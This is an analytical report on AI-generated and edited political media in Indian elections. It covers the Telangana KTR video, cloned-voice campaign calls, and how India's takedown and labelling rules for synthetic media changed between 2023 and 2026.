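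Studies of WhatsApp often rely on public groups. The political scientist Sumitra Badrinathan told CASI, a centre for the study of India at the University of Pennsylvania, that researchers have "close to no idea" what happens in private ones. Different material may well circulate there. *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) cites work on the 2019 general election that found misinformation on WhatsApp which never appeared on Twitter.

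Fact-checkers may have missed the forwarded clip of a Telangana minister that Outlook Business described in 2023, since no published fact-check of it is known. A consultant who sent a different fake to each constituency would be even harder to catch, because each clip might spread too little to count as viral.

This is a good reason to distrust any total, but a weaker reason to think that AI made up a large share of the fakes. The tipline received files from ordinary WhatsApp users, presumably including private forwards, and those too contained more crude audio than polished video. AI could make up most of the unseen fakes only if people used it much more in private groups than everywhere else, and edited clips spread through those groups just as easily. Even so, 1% of the messages that 500 million people send each other could be an enormous number.

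### Voices used with permission

Candidates paid for large numbers of AI-generated messages. The company iToConnect told WIRED that it made 25 million personalised AI calls in Telangana and neighbouring Andhra Pradesh in the two weeks before those states voted, up from the 20 million it claimed for the 2023 state elections. Nationally, one of India's largest business messaging operators put the number of voice-clone calls at more than 50 million in the two months before voting began. These figures come from the industry that sells the calls. Estimates for single campaigns vary. WIRED reported that Shakti Singh Rathore, a BJP politician in Ajmer, wanted to reach 300,000 voters with a clone of himself. *Generative AI and Its Influence on India's 2024 Elections* (Dhanuraj, Harilal and Solomon, 2024) gives the figure as 1.2 million.

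Campaigns sometimes interpreted permission loosely. In Tamil Nadu, a company placed calls in the voice of J. Jayalalithaa, a former chief minister who died in 2016, with the consent of her party but not of her family. Elsewhere, calls used a clone of Modi's voice, built from speeches available online, to endorse a local candidate. Fact-checkers would seldom have counted these calls even if they had heard them, because a candidate who asks for a vote in a cloned voice isn't misrepresenting what the candidate wants.

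### Why hostile deepfakes were scarce

*Generative Propaganda* offers an explanation based on interviews with 72 people, 37 of them in India, where the researchers spent most of June 2024 talking to fact-checkers, journalists, influencers and political consultants. The study sorts AI portrayals of politicians by whether the AI is obvious and whether the portrayal is flattering. It reserves the word "deepfake" for one of the four resulting types:

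| | AI is obvious | AI is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes the politician | Soft fake, such as a cloned voice singing a song | Auth fake, such as a speech that a candidate has had dubbed into other languages |
| Attacks the politician | Deep roast, such as rivals' faces in a comic film scene | Deepfake, such as a speech altered to add a controversial statement |

Indian creators mostly avoided hostile fakes meant to deceive. They wanted to persuade, and a cartoonish image could do that without fooling anyone. Deceiving people was also risky. One influencer had become more careful about facts after an arrest. Jadoun stopped making deepfakes for a while after the Rashmika Mandanna scandal and later put visible watermarks on his work. The head of a marketing firm said that the industry was too small to hide in, and that nobody would hire him again if he got caught. A hostile fake also has to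 seem plausible, or to arrive when people are unsure what is going on, such as in the media blackout just before a vote. The KTR video came out at such a time, though it was not plausible.

The study gives much less weight to technical obstacles. Skilled creators could avoid commercial safeguards by running open-source models on their own computers, and campaigns could get around the platforms' limits by paying influencers or messaging voters directly.

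Jadoun told WIRED that he had received more than 250 messages asking for unauthorised deepfakes of opponents and similar material. According to New Lines Magazine, one client wanted him to turn a genuine but damaging video of the client's own candidate into a convincing deepfake so that the candidate could discredit the allegations, which would have been a deliberate use of the liar's dividend.

People who sell "ethical" AI have good reason to describe themselves as restrained, and those who agree to an interview are likely to be the ones with a reputation to protect. The consultant who admitted using a deepfake spoke to Outlook Business anonymously. The researchers worked in Bangalore, Delhi and Mumbai, so the study provides little evidence of how campaigns behaved in Hyderabad.

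Fear of the law better explains why some people made no fakes than why others edited footage instead of using AI. The police brought forgery charges over the Shah clip without needing to show that anyone had used AI. People who had already decided to deceive probably chose edited clips because they were quick to make, cost almost nothing and kept the politician's real voice.

Concern for reputation did not restrain everyone, either. The Telangana Congress posted the dubbed Kodangal clip and the KTR video within weeks of each other on its official account, which is about as traceable as a source can be. Neither post is known to have led to a penalty. When the party's social media unit received the Shah clip on WhatsApp the next spring, its staff may have had little reason to expect the arrests that followed.

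## How the rules on faked election media changed after the Telangana vote

When the Telangana Congress posted the KTR video in November 2023, no rule set a deadline for Indian parties to take down a fake. Since May 2024, parties have had three hours to do so, and since February 2026, platforms such as X have had three hours to obey an official order. Neither change created a penalty for the party that posts the fake.

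### Advisories, 2023 to 2025

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) acted first, sending platforms an advisory letter on 26 December 2023 that urged them to follow existing law and reminded them to tell users what the IT Rules of 2021 prohibit. Under those rules, a platform had 36 hours to act on a court or government order and 24 hours to act on a complaint of impersonation. If KTR had complained to X on the morning of the vote, X could lawfully have left the video up until the next morning.

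In March 2024 MeitY told platforms to get its permission before releasing AI tools that it considered unreliable. Waghre (2026), in *Synthetic Media in Elections and Politics in India*, links this to a minister's complaint about how Google's Gemini chatbot answered when asked whether Modi was a fascist. Two weeks later MeitY dropped the demand for permission but still asked for labels on synthetic media that could mislead people.

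The Election Commission was the first to address the parties, in an advisory of 6 May 2024. This was in the middle of the general election, eight days after Delhi Police opened their case over the doctored Amit Shah video. Waghre traces the advisory to a petition in the Delhi High Court. BOOM's *ECI Cracks Down On Deepfakes, Sets 3-Hour Deadline For Fake Content Removal* reports that a BJP delegation led by the IT minister had also asked the Commission for urgent measures a week before the advisory. The Commission's press note, *ECI directs responsible and ethical use of social media platforms* (2024), told parties to remove fake content within three hours of someone bringing it to their notice, and to warn the member responsible. Parties could still use AI. Waghre points out that the Commission did not define "notice" or set up any way of giving it.

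In January 2025 the Election Commission asked parties to label synthetic campaign material. That October it required the labels to cover at least 10% of the visible area, and the caption or the file's metadata to name whoever made the material. It also banned synthetic content that used a person's voice or likeness without consent, even if it was labelled.

### The 2026 changes to the IT Rules

Stricter binding duties for platforms took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after MeitY published its amendment to the IT Rules. The law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas called the timeline "aggressive" in its *Summary Note* (2026), and the amendment showed signs of haste. Six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) added references to the penal code in two places where the English text had cited only the code of criminal procedure.

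The shorter deadlines apply to all unlawful content, whether or not it involves AI, according to LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026). A platform that misses them risks losing its safe harbour, the protection in Section 79 of the IT Act from liability for what users post. Losing it exposes the platform to lawsuits or prosecution over the post itself.

| Measure | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Penalty |
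|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeitY advisory, December 2023 | Platforms | Content that the IT Rules already prohibit | No new deadline | None of its own |
| MeitY advisory, March 2024 | Platforms and AI providers | Unreliable AI tools; synthetic media that could mislead | Before release | None of its own |
| Election Commission, May 2024 | Parties | Notice of fake content | 3 hours | No new penalty |
| Election Commission, January and October 2025 | Parties | Use of synthetic campaign material | Label when posting | No new penalty |
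| IT Rules, February 2026 | Platforms | Court order or government notice | 3 hours (was 36) | Possible loss of safe harbour |
| IT Rules, February 2026 | Platforms | Complaint of impersonation | 2 hours (was 24) | Possible loss of safe harbour |
| IT Rules, February 2026 | Platforms | Permitted synthetic content | Label when it appears | Possible loss of safe harbour |

"No new penalty" means that the Commission still relies on reprimands under the Model Code, and the police on older offences such as forgery.

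On 6 August 2026, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, described the two- and three-hour deadlines to parliament as current law (ProKerala, *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown*, 2026). MeitY's advisories are still not binding in themselves. Under a draft from March 2026, a platform that ignored the ministry's directions could lose safe harbour (ThePrint, 2026). An official said in August that MeitY might bring this provision into force separately (Hindustan Times, *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances*, 2026), but it is not known to have done so by early December.

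### The KTR video under the present rules

Suppose a party's official account posts the KTR video at 7 am, when Telangana's polling stations opened in 2023. At 8 am KTR complains to the party, X and the Election Commission. The Commission, which directed X to take down posts in April 2024, sends X a formal notice at noon. Most polling stations close at 5 pm.

| Rule | If AI altered the video | If someone only trimmed it |
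|---|---|---|
| Commission's label and consent rules | Party is in breach from 7 am, even with a label | Probably no breach |
| Commission's removal rule | Party must remove it by 11 am | Probably the same |
| KTR's complaint to X | X must act by 10 am | Doubtful |
| Official notice to X | X must remove it by 3 pm | The same, if the video breaks a law |
| X's duty to label synthetic content | Applies from 7 am | Arguable |

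The Commission's press note covers information that is "patently false, untrue or misleading", which includes a deceptively trimmed clip. But Daily Excelsior's *Remove Fake Content Within 3 Hours* quotes a clause from the advisory that applies the deadline to "such deepfake audios/videos", so a party could argue that the deadline does not cover trimmed clips. It could also dispute when the three hours began. A strict reading would start them at 7 am, when the party knew about its own post, and require removal by 10 am, but a looser reading would let the party wait to hear from the Commission.

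KTR's complaint to X would be weaker against a trimmed clip, because the impersonation rule mentions artificially morphed images and a trimmed video shows his real face and his own words.

The labelling duty depends on MeitY's definition of synthetic content, which Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas describe as material that someone has "artificially or algorithmically" created or altered so that it appears real despite being false. That wording includes material made without AI. *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) notes that routine good-faith edits are exempt, but only if they preserve the original meaning. Cutting a video so that KTR seems to make Sharmila's appeal himself would change the meaning. The definition therefore probably covers the trimmed version, although X could reply that a genuine recording isn't synthetic, and no court is known to have ruled on this.

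Under the deadlines of November 2023, a notice sent at noon on polling day would have given X until midnight the following day, 31 hours after the polls closed. Now the official who has to issue the notice may cause more delay than X. If the Commission sent the notice after 2 pm, X could comply on time and still leave the video up until voting ended. A notice to X also wouldn't remove the copies that people had already forwarded on WhatsApp.

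### What parties' accounts posted next

The night before Maharashtra voted in November 2024, the BJP's official account posted what it called leaked audio clips implicating a member of a rival party in a scam. At least three of the clips appear to be AI-generated, according to analyses by BOOM and Logically Facts that Waghre cites. The posts went up at about 11 pm, so if someone had complained to the party at midnight, it would have had to remove them by 3 am, before voting began. The posts were still online in January 2026, and Waghre found no public evidence that the Commission had acted.

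The labelling advisory of January 2025 was not much more effective. On 27 January, days before the Delhi election, AAP posted a video of what it said was a palace built for Modi. Alt News' *Year in review* (2026) found a visible watermark in the video from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Viewers who knew the name could tell that the video was made with AI, but AAP's caption presented the palace as real.

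In September 2025 the BJP's Assam unit posted an AI video of Muslim "infiltrators" taking over the state. It ended with a message to choose one's vote carefully. The party deleted the video after criticism and police complaints, when it already had about 5 million views. Assam did not vote until 2026, so the Model Code was not yet in force there. The same month, the Bihar unit of Congress posted an AI video in which Modi's late mother scolds him. The Patna High Court ordered its removal about a week later. That was slow by the Commission's standard, but a court order binds a party in a way that an advisory does not.

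Alt News fact-checked 39 AI-generated images or videos in 2025, up from seven in 2024. Parties, politicians or news organisations had spread ten of the 39 as real. Alt News chooses what to check, but its choices alone are unlikely to explain a fivefold rise. Waghre argues that AI fakes were scarce in 2024 because the technology and the campaigns' skills were limited, not because parties held back. *Generative Propaganda* gave more weight to reputational and legal risk as reasons for the scarcity. The increase supports Waghre's view, because the tools improved greatly that year while the risks of getting caught changed much less.

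Assam, Kerala, Tamil Nadu, West Bengal and the territory of Puducherry voted in the spring of 2026, after the new IT Rules took effect. It is unclear how often anyone there used the shorter deadlines.

### Partisanship and free speech

Waghre mainly objects that the Commission seems unwilling to act against the BJP. Besides the Maharashtra audio, he cites anti-Muslim animated videos that the party posted during the 2024 campaign, and he found no evidence of any action over them. *CEC Gyanesh Kumar Urges ECI to Prevent Misinformation* (2026) reports that Kumar, the Chief Election Commissioner, told the Commission's media officers in July 2026 that all its actions rest on the constitution and electoral law, and cited high turnout as proof of public trust. But turnout is poor evidence of fair enforcement, since people who distrust the Commission still have reasons to vote.

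A better defence is that Congress is not known to have faced action over the KTR video either, which suggests that enforcement was generally slow as well as possibly biased. But slow enforcement helps whoever posts the most fakes, and the most divisive AI material Waghre describes came from BJP accounts.

The IT Rules raise a similar problem because governments issue many of the takedown notices. Officials can send them through Sahyog, a portal that Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) calls contentious. The home ministry's cybercrime centre, which set up the portal, also brought the Delhi complaint over the Shah video. A party in government therefore has a quicker route to a takedown than its opponents do.

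Free-speech advocates also object to the speed. Singh reports concerns that platforms with so little time will rely on automated systems, which could also remove satire and political commentary. Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral, and on polling day they are plainly right. The government has added some safeguards. Notices must now give reasons, and on 2 December 2026 MeitY advised platforms to share them with affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). This is only advice, and it does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A, a separate power in the IT Act. Learning the reasons after a removal also doesn't make up for a post being offline on polling day.

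The draft of March 2026 worries critics more. In *India proposed rules to expand online censorship* (2026), Human Rights Watch called on the government to withdraw it, partly because it would treat ordinary users who comment on news like registered publishers. In October 2026, during protests over Gyanesh Kumar, MeitY sent platforms a letter urging them to act quickly on misleading content, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). Under the draft, which would make advisories binding, a platform that ignored such a letter could lose its safe harbour.

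### Telangana under Congress

Since taking office, Congress has also complained about AI fakes. In the spring of 2025, the state began clearing about 400 acres of wooded land at Kancha Gachibowli, next to the University of Hyderabad. Students protested, and pictures of fleeing deer and peacocks spread online. The government accused its critics of inflaming the dispute with AI images, and police sent a notice to Smita Sabharwal, a senior civil servant who had reshared one. Some of the pictures were AI-generated. The Supreme Court halted the clearing on 3 April.

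On 7 September 2026, BRS legislators clashed with police outside the Assembly. Two days later, photographs circulated that appeared to show them manhandling officers, including women. BRS called the pictures "100% fake & manufactured using Generative AI" and threatened legal action against media outlets that spread them, according to *Govt Photos Are Fake, Used AI* (Kumar, 2026) on the Telugu news site Gulte. Congress supporters replied with videos of the scuffle. KTR maintained that BRS leaders had attacked nobody, and the party complained to the cybercrime police, according to Telangana Today's *KTR warns legal action over Congress’s AI-generated fake images* (2026).

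The government did not explain clearly where the pictures came from. The state's publicity department denied issuing them and pointed to the chief minister's office. A representative of that office told South First that the pictures were real and that the office had passed them to reporters unofficially (*‘100% fake’: BRS calls scuffle photos AI-generated, CMO says ‘unofficial’ release*, 2026). Addanki Dayakar, a Congress legislator, said that newspaper photographers and television crews had recorded the events (Webindia123, *People should not trust his words*, 2026).

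No independent test of the photographs is known. The videos are evidence that a scuffle happened, but they do not authenticate any particular picture. If Dayakar is right, the pictures should be easy to check, because the photographers would have the original files and other cameras would have caught the same moments from different angles. Neither side is known to have produced such a comparison.

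If the photographs are genuine, KTR was seeking a liar's dividend, and the new rules could help him get it. A legislator who appears in one of the photographs could complain to a platform that it is an artificially morphed image, and the platform would have two hours to decide, probably without the original file. Platforms could therefore remove a real photograph under the same deadline that could have made them remove the fake KTR video on polling day.
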